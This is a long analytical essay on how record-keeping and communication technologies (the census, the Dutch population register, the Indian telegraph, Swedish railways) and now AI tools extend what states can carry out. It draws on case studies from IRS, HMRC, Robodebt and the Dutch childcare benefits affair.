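Medieval kings, too, could find out what their subjects had, but they depended on their magnates to collect any of it. In 1085 William the Conqueror ordered the survey of England that became the Domesday Book, an inventory of who held which land and what it was worth. Yet Mann estimates that in the following century even the strongest European states took less than 2 per cent of national product. Heldring estimates that modern governments collect and spend up to 40 per cent.

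### The census

Domesday was mainly an inventory of land and what stood on it. A modern census lists people one by one, and governments began to take such censuses regularly only around 1800. In an early version of *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016) list what distinguishes a modern census from older counts. The law obliges people to answer. The count covers everyone in a fixed territory and records each person separately, at roughly the same moment. The government repeats it at regular intervals and publishes the totals.

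Sweden's count of 1749 has been called the first modern census of a populous country. Parish clergy compiled the tables from their registers of births, deaths and marriages, without anyone going door to door. The Swedish crown thus learned about its subjects from records the church was already keeping for religious purposes.

The census made it easier for a ministry to find out how many people of a given kind, such as men fit for the army, lived in a district. Local authorities had always known this because they lived there, but now the ministry didn't have to ask them each time and wonder whether they were telling the truth. It still needed recruiting officers to fetch the men and tax collectors to visit the workshops.

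In the published version of the paper, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020) traced the spread of this ability across 85 states from 1789 to the present. They recorded whether a state regularly held a reliable census, kept civil registers of events such as births and marriages, kept a population register, had a permanent statistical agency and regularly published a statistical yearbook. To combine the five into one index of "information capacity", they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each institution like an exam question and each state's information capacity like a pupil's ability. In a simple form of such a model:

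probability that state *i* has institution *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the state's information capacity, *b* is how demanding the institution is, and *a* is how sharply the institution separates well-informed states from others. A state whose capacity matches the demand (*θ* = *b*) has an even chance of having the institution. The index gives more weight to institutions that separate states sharply than to those that states acquire more or less at random.

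Brambor and colleagues define state capacity as the strength of the causal link between a government's policies and what people then do. Nobody can observe this link directly, and they warn against inferring it from outcomes such as low crime, as one of Soifer's measures does, because claims about the effects of state capacity then risk being circular. They instead measure the institutions a state uses to gather information, because information strengthens the link across many policies and researchers can check whether a state had those institutions. Their index cannot distinguish a register used to pay pensions from one used to help the police round people up.

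Their main finding is that extensions of the right to vote went together with higher information capacity, while increases in political competition did not. The association doesn't show which came first. A government that enfranchises more people needs lists of voters, and the new voters may demand services that require more records. Either way, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a government answers to fewer of its subjects as it learns more about them.

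Some people wanted a census to hold governments in check. The 2016 version of the paper cites historical work on early nineteenth-century Britain, where many advocates of the census distrusted ministers and hoped that statistics would guard against corruption. The United States held its 1790 census to share out seats in Congress. Publication made it possible to use a census as a check on government, because opposition politicians could use the printed totals as easily as ministers could.

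### Population registers and persecution

Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, separate three kinds of population data by the harm that officials can do with them. Macrodata are totals for large areas such as provinces, and they are of little use for planning an arrest. Mesodata are totals for areas as small as a village or a city block, and a patrol can use them to decide where to look. Microdata identify individuals, which published totals don't. A population register consists of microdata that officials keep up to date, including each person's current address.

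The Netherlands completed such a register before the German invasion of 1940. H. W. Methorst, who directed the Dutch statistical office, had promoted it in 1938 as a system that would follow each person from cradle to grave, simplify municipal administration and assist social research. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of population registration, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. These registers and the related identity cards helped the occupiers find people and deport them to the death camps. About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent of Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent in France.

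How much of that difference the registers explain is open to dispute. Seltzer and Anderson cite a senior German official in the occupied Netherlands and the British historian Bob Moore, both of whom stressed the importance of registration. But the three countries also differed in how they were occupied. A German civilian administration ran the Netherlands, a military one ran Belgium, and southern France remained unoccupied until November 1942. Any of these differences could have affected how many people the Germans deported.

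A comparison within the Netherlands is more persuasive, because everyone there lived under the same occupation regime. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, although one might expect foreigners to have fewer friends to hide them. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration. This is plausible, but people who had fled the Nazis once may also have been quicker to go into hiding. The registers probably led to many deaths, but the death rates alone can't show how much of the 33-percentage-point gap between the Netherlands and Belgium is due to the registers.

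Seltzer and Anderson's American cases show how much labour it takes to use a list to control people. In 1884 officials at the San Carlos reservation, in what is now Arizona, counted the Apache and other inhabitants and issued numbered brass tags. The shape of a tag indicated the tribe, and a letter indicated the band. Each man had to wear his tag at all times and produce it on demand, and the authorities severely punished anyone who failed to. The tags cost very little, but the system relied on soldiers and agents on the spot to inspect them.

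The Dutch case fits the wording of the amplifier reading, since the register did not bring the Germans to power or release them from any duty to the Dutch public. But it should trouble anyone who finds that reading reassuring. Mann's Red Queen had trouble catching people who were out of her sight, and the register removed that protection. A democratic government had created it for ordinary administrative reasons, and the Germans inherited it when they took control of the state.

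### The telegraph in British India

When Lord Dalhousie became governor-general of India in 1848, a letter took two weeks or more to get from Bombay to Calcutta. *A double-edged sword* (Headrick, 2010) describes how his engineers began building the main telegraph lines in 1853. A year later Dalhousie told a friend that the government had exchanged messages between the two cities in less than a day, when the same exchange would previously have taken a month. He called this a political reinforcement. Contact with London took longer to improve. Until the 1830s a letter took four to six months each way. The overland telegraph of 1865 took more than six days on average, and operators who knew little English often garbled the text. In 1870 a British-owned undersea cable cut the time to about six hours.

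The rebellion of 1857 was the telegraph's first serious test. *Tracing the Telecom Growth* (Dasgupta, 2020) recounts that on 11 May two young telegraph officers in Delhi warned the military authorities at Ambala that the mutiny had reached the city. British officials later credited the telegraph with saving India. In *Did the Telegraph Save the British in 1857?*, Singh (2007), a retired Indian general, calls it perhaps the most important reason for the British victory. He thinks British rule might have ended ninety years earlier if the rebels had understood the telegraph's value and disrupted it. Dasgupta, however, warns against overstating the telegraph's role as a source of information that year.

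The caution seems right. Only the trunk lines existed in 1857, and Headrick himself attributes the rebellion's failure largely to the fact that it did not spread beyond Hindustan, the northern plain. Singh's list of the usual explanations includes the active support of Sikhs and Gurkhas for the British, and the fact that the armies of Madras and Bombay stayed out of the revolt. The British could use the telegraph to summon troops sooner, but only if loyal troops were available.

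Ancient empires had kept their fast messengers for official business, but the British government opened its telegraph lines and mail steamers to paying customers from the start because it could not pay for them alone. Shipping firms and merchants used the networks to follow prices, and the news agency Reuters opened an office in Bombay in 1866. Overseas telegrams remained a luxury, but within India a sixteen-word message cost one rupee, which the Indian middle class could afford.

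Indian nationalists also used the telegraph. After the viceroy, Lord Curzon, announced in 1904 that he would divide the province of Bengal, protesters there organised a boycott of British goods. News of the boycott travelled by post and telegraph, helped by the government's decision to lower the rates for press telegrams. Unlike the revolt of 1857, the movement spread to other parts of India. Later the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, kept its regional offices in touch by letter and telegram. During the Second World War, its leaders called on supporters to cut the telegraph wires.

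Headrick concludes that the communications the British built in India to make their rule permanent undermined it instead. This persuasively explains how a national movement could form in so large a country, but the telegraph's contribution is hard to separate from that of railways, cheap post and newspapers, which spread over the same decades and which Headrick also credits. The Indian National Congress might have been able to organise by train and letter, though more slowly.

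The government tried to control the traffic but had too few reliable staff. By 1919 it had fined about 300 newspapers and 350 presses, yet it had too few people to read everything Indians printed, and most of those it had were English-speaking Indians who sympathised with the nationalists. In 1908 striking telegraph employees used the telegraph to spread their strike across India and Burma. The government ended the strike by making concessions to the European and Eurasian signallers, while dismissing many of the poorly paid Indian workers.

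The telegraph probably made Britain's officials in India more answerable to London, because a viceroy who could receive instructions within hours had less excuse for acting first and reporting later. Telegrams had already allowed ministers in Paris and London to interfere with commanders in the field during the Crimean War, a few years before the rebellion. The telegraph could hardly have made officials less answerable to Indians, since they had never answered to them in any regular way.

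### Railways and Swedish school inspectors

Swedish railways offer something closer to an experiment than the telegraph in 1857, because of a dispute over village schools. A law of 1842 required each parish to have a school. The national government wanted permanent schools that also taught geography and history. Many parishes preferred a cheaper ambulatory school, which moved from place to place, and local priests mainly wanted children to learn the catechism. In 1861 parliament decided to appoint inspectors to press the government's case. Travel took up much of their time, and one spent 262 days of 1862 away from home, often in a carriage on bad roads.

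Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall (2021), in *Railroads and Reform*, asked whether inspectors who could travel by train got more of what the government wanted. They used official figures from 1868 for 170 deaneries, church districts made up of several parishes, and found out where each of the 36 inspectors lived. Their central model, slightly simplified, is:

outcome = *α* + *β*₁ × rail + *β*₂ × near + *β*₃ × (rail × near) + controls + error

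The outcome is, for example, the share of children in permanent schools. "Rail" equals 1 if both the deanery and the inspector's home district had a station, and 0 otherwise. "Near" equals 1 if the deanery lay within 30 kilometres of the inspector's home, about as far as a horse-drawn vehicle could go and return in a day. The effect of a rail link is *β*₁ for a remote deanery and *β*₁ + *β*₃ for a nearby one. If trains helped by carrying inspectors, *β*₁ should be positive and *β*₃ negative, because inspectors didn't need a train to reach nearby deaneries.

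Railways also bring trade, money and new ideas, any of which might lead a village to build a school, so Cermeño and colleagues added a separate variable for whether the deanery had a station. Some deaneries had one while their inspector lived far from any railway, so they enjoyed the other benefits of trains without the easier inspections. The researchers also included unbuilt lines that parliament had planned, reasoning that a planned line might indicate a favoured district but could not yet make inspections easier.

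Where an inspector could reach remote schools by train, a considerably higher proportion of the schools were permanent. More children there also learned geography and history, although Cermeño and colleagues are less confident that the railway caused this. The figures cover a single year, so they compare different places, not the same place before and after its station opened. The 170 deaneries also shared only 36 inspectors, so they aren't fully independent cases, which the researchers allowed for in their standard errors. Even so, this is much better evidence than a grateful official's remark about the telegraph, because it links a technique to what a state got done in particular villages.

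School inspectors had no power to give orders in 1868. They relied mainly on embarrassing bad districts in their annual reports, so the railway strengthened the state by bringing a respected person into the schoolroom more often. Local people found ways to respond. One station master's son recalled that his father ran to the telephone to warn the schools as soon as the inspector left the station.

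The railway that helped the ministry supervise Swedish parishes also helped its critics organise in them. A study summarised in the University of Warwick's *Trains of Thought* found that people's ability to travel by rail was a key reason why membership of social movements spread. These movements included trade unions, leftist parties, temperance societies and churches independent of the state, all of which pressed for democracy. By 1910, according to the Economic History Society's *Trains of thought*, 700,000 Swedes belonged to at least one such group.

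### Techniques without a planner

The historian Patrick Joyce and the sociologist Chandra Mukerji would object to much of this description, because it treats "the state" as a single actor that uses tools to carry out a plan. They see a state as a collection of many sites, such as schools, post offices and archives, each solving its own problems in its own way. These sites share logistical power, the use of material things to shape what is politically possible. Joyce and Mukerji contrast it with strategic power, which people exercise over one another through threats and claims to legitimacy.

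Joyce and Mukerji's examples include the Canal du Midi, which Louis XIV's administration built to connect Toulouse with the Mediterranean through a region whose loyalty to the king was doubtful. The canal changed the value and use of land there, and local nobles had to go through royal agents to protect their position, without anyone needing to threaten them. Joyce and Mukerji criticise James C. Scott for writing as if techniques of government embodied the purposes of the elites who planned them. In their view, states are often short-sighted, and much of what their infrastructure does is unintended.

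Sweden's parliament routed the main railway lines through the interior for military reasons and to develop poor regions, and political quarrels delayed some of the other lines. Better school inspection was a by-product of the railways. In India, nationalists also used the telegraph that Dalhousie built, though he certainly did not build it for them.

The Dutch register supports only part of the argument. Its designers did not intend it for persecution, but one office was using it for that within a year of the invasion. Joyce and Mukerji also hold that elites who must govern through impersonal systems lose some of their autonomy. This may be true of French nobles who needed a royal engineer's goodwill, but the occupiers of the Netherlands do not seem to have lost any autonomy by using a card index.

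Their objection does expose a weakness in the word "amplifier", because a new technique can change what officials try to do as well as increase their capacity to do it. A ministry that has never been able to visit remote schools is unlikely to have a detailed policy on what they teach. In his definition, Mann emphasizes carrying out decisions and takes the decisions themselves as given.

### What the cases have in common

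| Technique | Task that became cheaper | Who still did the rest | Who else acquired it | Were rulers less answerable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Recording property and debts; sending exact instructions | Scribes, local notables, soldiers | Traders, priests and small states, after about two thousand years | Varied: it served both despotic and non-despotic states |
| Census | Knowing who lives in a district without asking local authorities | Clergy or enumerators, tax collectors, recruiting officers | Anyone who could read the published totals | Apparently not: information capacity rose with the suffrage |
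| Population register | Finding a named person | Registrars and police | Whoever took over the state | Not because of the register, but people lost the protection of being hard to find |
| Telegraph | Sending news and orders over long distances | Operators, censors, troops | Merchants, newspapers and nationalists, almost from the start | No: officials in India probably answered more to London, and nationalists could organise |
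| Railway | Visiting remote places | Inspectors, teachers, parish boards | Passengers, including unions and independent churches | No sign of it: movements for democracy spread by train |

As the amplifier reading predicts, none of these techniques made rulers less answerable by itself. But five cases are a small sample, and several come from countries that were becoming more democratic for other reasons, so it would be unwise to infer a general rule from them.

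Every ruler in the table still needed staff to read messages, decide what to do about them and make others comply. When information became easier to obtain, the state often needed more people. British India had 700 post offices in 1854 and 12,970 in 1900, and runners still carried the mail from them to the villages. These cases therefore provide little evidence about a technique that could do the reading and deciding itself.

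Rulers had to work through their staff, but this restrained them only when the staff were willing to obstruct them. Indian telegraph clerks went on strike, and a Swedish station master telephoned ahead. But Lentz, who was in charge of a register of the whole Dutch population, quickly adapted it when the German government asked for names.

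## How AI changes what an administration can carry out

AI can do some of the reading and deciding that writing, the census and the telegraph left to officials, so its effect on the state's reach should be visible in how an office handles individual cases.

If a family in Britain receives child benefit but may have moved abroad, the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), has to collect information about where the family lives, interpret it, decide whether the family still qualifies, act on the decision by paying or stopping the money, and check that its officials did all this properly. Most decisions about taxes, benefits and visas go through the same five steps. AI makes some of these steps much cheaper and barely affects others.

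### Collecting information

Governments hold far more information than their staff can use, partly because much of it is on paper. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes four projects at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to extract data from scanned tax forms. The IRS also uses voice bots and chatbots to answer taxpayers' questions, and they handled about 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025. Nobody knows how many of those taxpayers got the help they needed, because the IRS's data on chatbot performance is unreliable, according to the watchdog findings in Bramwell's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (2026).

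An office can learn more by combining its records with another office's. In 2025 HMRC used Home Office records of air travel to look for child benefit claimants who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) documents this exercise, which needed only ordinary data matching and no language model, in more detail than is available for most AI projects. The travel records showed that people intended to fly, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border from Ireland appeared never to have returned. Better analysis of the flight records could not have corrected this, because they didn't include the journey home.

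Sometimes an office treats a gap in its records as proof that a person doesn't exist. Between 2016 and 2018, the Indian state of Jharkhand cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to "ghost" beneficiaries. The Wire reports that close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards in a sample survey belonged to genuine households. Törnberg and Uitermark argue in *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic Tyranny* that official categories become real by force of law. Jharkhand's ration system treated these households as nonexistent, and their cards were cancelled on that basis.

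AI also gives officials more to read. The IRS and the US Treasury have been receiving an overwhelming number of public comments on proposed tax rules, many of them AI-generated, as Cohn reports in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (2026).

### Interpreting it

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested two AI tools on asylum cases in 2024. One summarised interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. The other searched for official information about the applicant's country. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with the first tool took 23 minutes (32 per cent) less to review a transcript than a comparison group. Officials with the second spent 37 minutes less on research per case. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tools.

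The real savings may have been smaller. Technical specialists read every summary before officials could use it, and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes come from the officials' own logs, so they probably leave out the specialists' time. The pilots were also small, with 334 logged cases in the group that used the summaries. But the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those of 2024 and should make fewer such mistakes.

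What software finds also depends on what an office sets it to look for. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. Among those claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

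To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Ordinary audits reveal errors only in returns the IRS has already picked, so the researchers needed random ones to simulate other ways of picking. When they set the software to look for overclaimed credits, as the IRS's main programme for these claimants does, it picked Black claimants more often than others. When they set it to look for the largest total of unreported tax, it picked them less often. The biggest underreporters among these claimants were people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black.

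So the disparity came largely from a policy choice about which errors to pursue. Elzayn and colleagues also found signs that the prediction model added to it. A better model might remove that part of the disparity, but if it were built for the same goal, it would still direct audits at the same kind of error. The alternative goal would have uncovered more unpaid tax but at a higher cost per audit, which may be one reason an agency short of auditors would not choose it.

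### Deciding the case

Governments have been cautious about letting AI decide cases. GAO found that in most of the IRS's AI systems for tax compliance and fraud, the software produces a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to pursue it. A British minister said in April 2026 that officials cannot use the asylum summary tool to decide a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). In an October 2026 answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Britain's benefits department said that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This wording does not rule out software that helps staff choose which claims to look at. The same answer mentions investment in up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff.

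Leaving the decision to an official doesn't remove the legal risk. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, describes a legal opinion that the asylum tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, warns that errors in the summaries could add to court backlogs. These concerns remain unproven, and the pilots gave no sign that the tools made decisions worse. Saving an hour on the first decision also makes little difference to applicants who appeal, because asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in 2025, according to EIN.

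Administrations decide some cases without anyone weighing the evidence. Elzayn and colleagues explain that about 70 per cent of US audits take place by post, and that if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows whatever it was querying. Decisions of this kind are the easiest to make in greater numbers because a computer can send the letter and record the missing reply. But a missing reply is poor evidence of a false claim, since low-income households in particular may struggle to understand the notice or obtain the documents.

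### Acting on the decision

Computers are good at paying people, provided the money reaches the right person. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) tested this with the government of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The study randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people, introduced biometric "Smartcards" for pensions and for a public works scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. Locally hired bank employees checked each recipient's identity and paid out cash in the village.

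Workers on the scheme in the Smartcard areas got their wages 6 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. The money lost between the government and the recipient, known as "leakage", fell by 41 per cent. These averages cover whole subdistricts, including the roughly half of payments that had not yet moved to the new system after two years.

Muralidharan and colleagues also looked at which part of the reform produced which improvement. Payments became faster only in villages that had switched to the new payment system, where people with and without Smartcards benefited equally. Leakage fell only among people with the cards. This breakdown wasn't part of the randomised design, so it is less certain than the main results, but it suggests that biometrics reduced theft, while faster payment came from changing who paid people and where.

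Stopping a payment is even easier than making one. HMRC suspended a family's child benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, and only then asked for evidence. Collecting a debt from someone who won't pay takes longer. A computer can record that an asylum seeker has been refused, but somebody still has to find that person and escort them out of the country, and policing requires the same kind of work.

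IRS revenue from collections rose by 17 per cent between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, mainly because of automated notices, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. The IRS sent about 3.2 million notices to people who hadn't filed a return, after sending none in 2023. But it had paused such notices on and off during the pandemic, so much of the increase was a return to normal. The letters presumably work because people expect tougher enforcement if they ignore them, and that enforcement still requires staff.

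AI extends the state's reach unevenly. An agency can stop payments to someone who depends on them without its staff leaving the office, but it has more difficulty collecting a debt from someone who can afford a lawyer.

### Checking the officials

Mann's emperors had trouble controlling their agents as well as their subjects. Modern governments have a milder version of this problem, and the Smartcards helped with it. Before the reform, local officials in Andhra Pradesh could report that a villager had worked, claim the wages and keep them, without the villager knowing. This became harder once payment required the villager's biometrics. The share of households that reported working on the scheme rose by 7.1 percentage points, and earnings from it rose by 24 per cent, although the government spent no more on it. Muralidharan and colleagues explain that officials now had to provide real work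 in order to claim wages for it. The reform clearly increased the state's infrastructural power, and villagers benefited.

The IRS uses AI to supervise its staff more directly. Two of the systems GAO describes monitor employees' activity on IRS computers for suspicious behaviour, and officials then decide whether to investigate.

Such tools help senior officials supervise junior ones. They would probably not have caught HMRC's mistakes over child benefit, because nobody broke any rules. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had no single senior official in charge, and that operational managers took key decisions without enough scrutiny. The IRS has had similar problems overseeing AI. GAO found that the agency's inventory of AI systems left out several tools for building criminal cases, and the team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025. Cohn reports in *IRS's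 AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) that by September 2026 the IRS was using AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

### How the remaining human work limits the total

An invented example shows how much the slower steps matter. A tax office has 2 million staff hours a year and spends 40 on each audit, so it completes 50,000 audits a year. If AI takes over 32 of those 40 hours, each audit needs only 8 staff hours, and the office can complete 250,000 a year.

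Now suppose that taxpayers appeal against one audit in five, and that each appeal takes 20 staff hours. Spread over all audits, appeals add 4 hours to each, which raises the average cost to 12 hours and reduces the total to about 167,000. In general:

audits per year = *H* / (*h* + *p* × *a*)

Here *H* is total staff hours, *h* is the staff hours spent on the audit itself, *p* is the share of audits that lead to an appeal, and *a* is the staff hours per appeal.

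| Invented scenario | Staff hours per audit, with appeals | Audits a year | Appeals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no appeals | 40 | 50,000 | 0 |
| No AI, one in five appealed | 44 | about 45,000 | about 9,000 |
| AI, no appeals | 8 | 250,000 | 0 |
| AI, one in five appealed | 12 | about 167,000 | about 33,000 |
| AI, two in five appealed | 16 | 125,000 | 50,000 |
| AI does the whole audit, one in five appealed | 4 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

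The fair comparison is between the two rows in which taxpayers appeal one audit in five. AI cuts the staff time for the audit itself to a fifth, but the number of audits rises by a factor of only about 3.7. Even if AI did the entire audit, the office could not complete more than 500,000, because staff would spend all their time on appeals. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer engineering, which says that the parts of a job that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get.

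The share of audits that lead to an appeal could rise above one in five if faster audits contained more mistakes, or if taxpayers used AI to write their appeals. At two in five, the office completes half as many audits as it would with no appeals. The table also leaves out the tribunals, which would need enough judges for 33,000 cases a year instead of 9,000. AI could help with appeals as well, but a right of appeal gives little protection if the appellant can't get an independent hearing.

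The IRS came close to testing this in 2025, when it lost much of its workforce. Treasury leaders expected AI to help offset the cuts, according to TIGTA (2025), the agency's inspector general. By January 2026 the IRS had 17,517 people working on audits and collections, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. Revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that the agency started 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals.

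An IRS official told GAO that the agency might never use one AI model for choosing which returns to audit, because it might have no staff to carry out the audits. Officials also expected the staff shortage to affect later models. Fewer audits produce less data on which returns were wrong, and the IRS needs that data to train its software, especially after a change in tax law.

These figures show that AI had not made up for the lost auditors by the end of fiscal 2025, but they don't show that it cannot replace them. In June 2025, 61 per cent of the IRS's AI projects were still in development, and its research division had just lost 63 people who worked on AI. According to Taxgirl (2026), the division that audits small businesses started no new audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year because it didn't know what resources it would have. Enforcement collections then rose by 12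 per cent in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to a Treasury figure in Particle.news' *IRS Enforcement Slumps After 2025 Cuts as Early 2026 Shows Rebound*, though the rise may come from older cases.

Total US tax revenue nevertheless reached a record that year. Employers deduct most income tax from wages, which is Mann's power "through" society, and the state uses audits when that doesn't work. A government could therefore lose a third of its auditors but, at least for a while, much less than a third of its revenue.

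### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the invented tax office, an error takes up 20 hours of staff time. Two real cases show that the consequences can be much worse when an office automates a mistake.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover overpaid benefits. A person's entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied yearly totals. Staff had previously asked employers for the fortnightly figures. Under Robodebt, software spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights unless the person could prove otherwise.

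Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She earned A$13,000 over the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The software would count A$500 for every fortnight on benefits, A$6,500 in all, as undeclared income. In fact she had earned nothing in those months and had reported this correctly.

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights, which took only division and no machine learning. This let the government go from about 20,000 cases a year to about 20,000 a week at the scheme's height. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was not valid. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned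 the scheme in 2023 and revealed that officials had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law.

Robodebt shows that a government can carry out a decision without achieving its purpose. The number of people the government could pursue grew about fiftyfold. The purpose was to recover money that people owed, but many of them owed nothing, and the government had to refund hundreds of millions of dollars. Soifer distinguishes a state's capabilities from its effects on society, and in this case the capabilities rose sharply but the effects were not what anyone had intended.

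In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over more than a decade. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on past cases, to choose which applications officials should check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials did not know why the model had picked a case. If they found even a small fault, such as a missing receipt for part of the parents' own contribution, the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

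This all-or-nothing rule came from officials' harsh reading of the law, not from the model, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. The software directed the rule disproportionately at certain families, many of them of foreign descent. Human review was already in place, but it did not prevent the harm because the reviewers were applying the same rule.

Courts, parliaments and the press eventually stopped both schemes, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. This supports the amplifier reading's claim that the old checks still work on a state with a longer reach, but they took years. The number of people an automated error harms depends on the error rate, the number of cases per week and the number of weeks before somebody stops it. Automation increases the weekly caseload without making courts faster. The victims also had little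 influence, which fits Mann's remark that even democracies can act despotically towards individuals and marginal minorities.

### Whether better systems can correct this

HMRC's child benefit checks followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff compared each match from the travel data with payroll records before contacting anyone. They dropped the 12 per cent of matches in which the claimant was still working in Britain. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC could not use its experienced staff as planned and brought in temporary staff instead. HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. It also used travel data going back five years instead of one.

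By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments. Claimants who had travelled to European Economic Area countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions. The National Audit Office estimates that 38 per cent of the cases proved ineligible, compared with 54 per cent in the pilot, and that 59 per cent were eligible or dropped out because of payroll checks. If the 59 per cent applies to all the enquiries, about 14,000 families had their money stopped for no good reason. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) gives similar corrected figures from HMRC, with 9,600 of 23,800 claimants having received money incorrectly. HMRC puts the savings from this rollout at £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had initially assumed for the year.

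HMRC's response is a good example for people who think that better systems can correct such errors. It changed the process within two to four weeks after problems emerged, whereas Robodebt lasted for years. It restored a simpler payroll check, let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, and apologised. When the process resumed in March 2026, HMRC checked payroll records first and gave families a month to reply before stopping any money. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, welcomed the audit in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Marks (2026).

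The corrections reduced the number of cases HMRC could open, at least at first. HMRC capped new cases at 50 a week, and then at 100. At 100 a week, the 23,794 cases it had opened in about three months would have taken more than four and a half years. HMRC plans to raise the cap as it gains confidence, so the slowdown may last only briefly while it gets the process right.

Experience in India also suggests that a system's design matters more than its technology. Muralidharan and colleagues found no loss of access to benefits in Andhra Pradesh, where biometric checks came with an easier way to get paid. When Jharkhand's subsidised food programme introduced stricter identity requirements, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) found in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* that corruption fell but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drawing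 on more than a decade of such research, they recommend providing offline alternatives for when the check fails, and using biometrics to improve people's experience rather than mainly to save money.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors dispute even the claim that Jharkhand gained something in return. They call the summary of the findings misleading and argue that the fall in corruption came from a short-lived episode that doesn't alter their diagnosis of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues have defended their interpretation. The two sides disagree about how much corruption the reform prevented, but neither disputes that it excluded people entitled to food.

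A more forward-looking reply is that advanced AI could do the work that was not done in these cases. HMRC dropped its payroll check because temporary staff found it too difficult, but a current model could probably compare two sets of records and explain the results. Given a student's payslips, it could also have detected that all her earnings came from the first half of the year. I expect this would prevent many errors like those in Robodebt, where the information existed but nobody checked it.

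AI can lower an office's error rate and still increase its total errors if the office handles many more cases. If the invented tax office gets 10 per cent of its 50,000 annual audits wrong, it makes 5,000 errors a year. If AI halves the error rate and the office completes 250,000 audits, it makes 12,500. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra audits achieve and how easily the affected taxpayers can get errors corrected.

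Australia has been slow to try again. Services Australia, which pays benefits, described its machine learning for fraud and debt as a "long, long way" from ready for use, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*. An opinion piece, The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026), argues that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to give governments an excuse for secretive and poor decisions. Better software would not solve that problem, since the officials behind Robodebt went ahead despite a warning about the law.

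Better software also doesn't determine who has to prove what, or who goes without money in the meantime. Robodebt made people disprove a debt, and HMRC at first stopped paying families and then made them prove where they lived. HMRC later gave families a month to reply before it stopped their payments, a change that required no new technology.

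## Surveillance and policing as a test of the distinction

Police surveillance is a harder test of the amplifier reading than benefits administration, because it can weaken people's ability to object. A family that loses its child benefit by mistake can appeal or get a newspaper to take up its case. But a camera that helps police find a burglar can also help them find the organiser of a protest.

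### Where Mann's two dimensions meet

Under Mann's definitions, a camera network that lets police find anyone in a city seems to increase the state's infrastructural power, because it helps the state carry out its decisions. It seems to leave despotic power unchanged, since rulers still need the same people's agreement before they decide.

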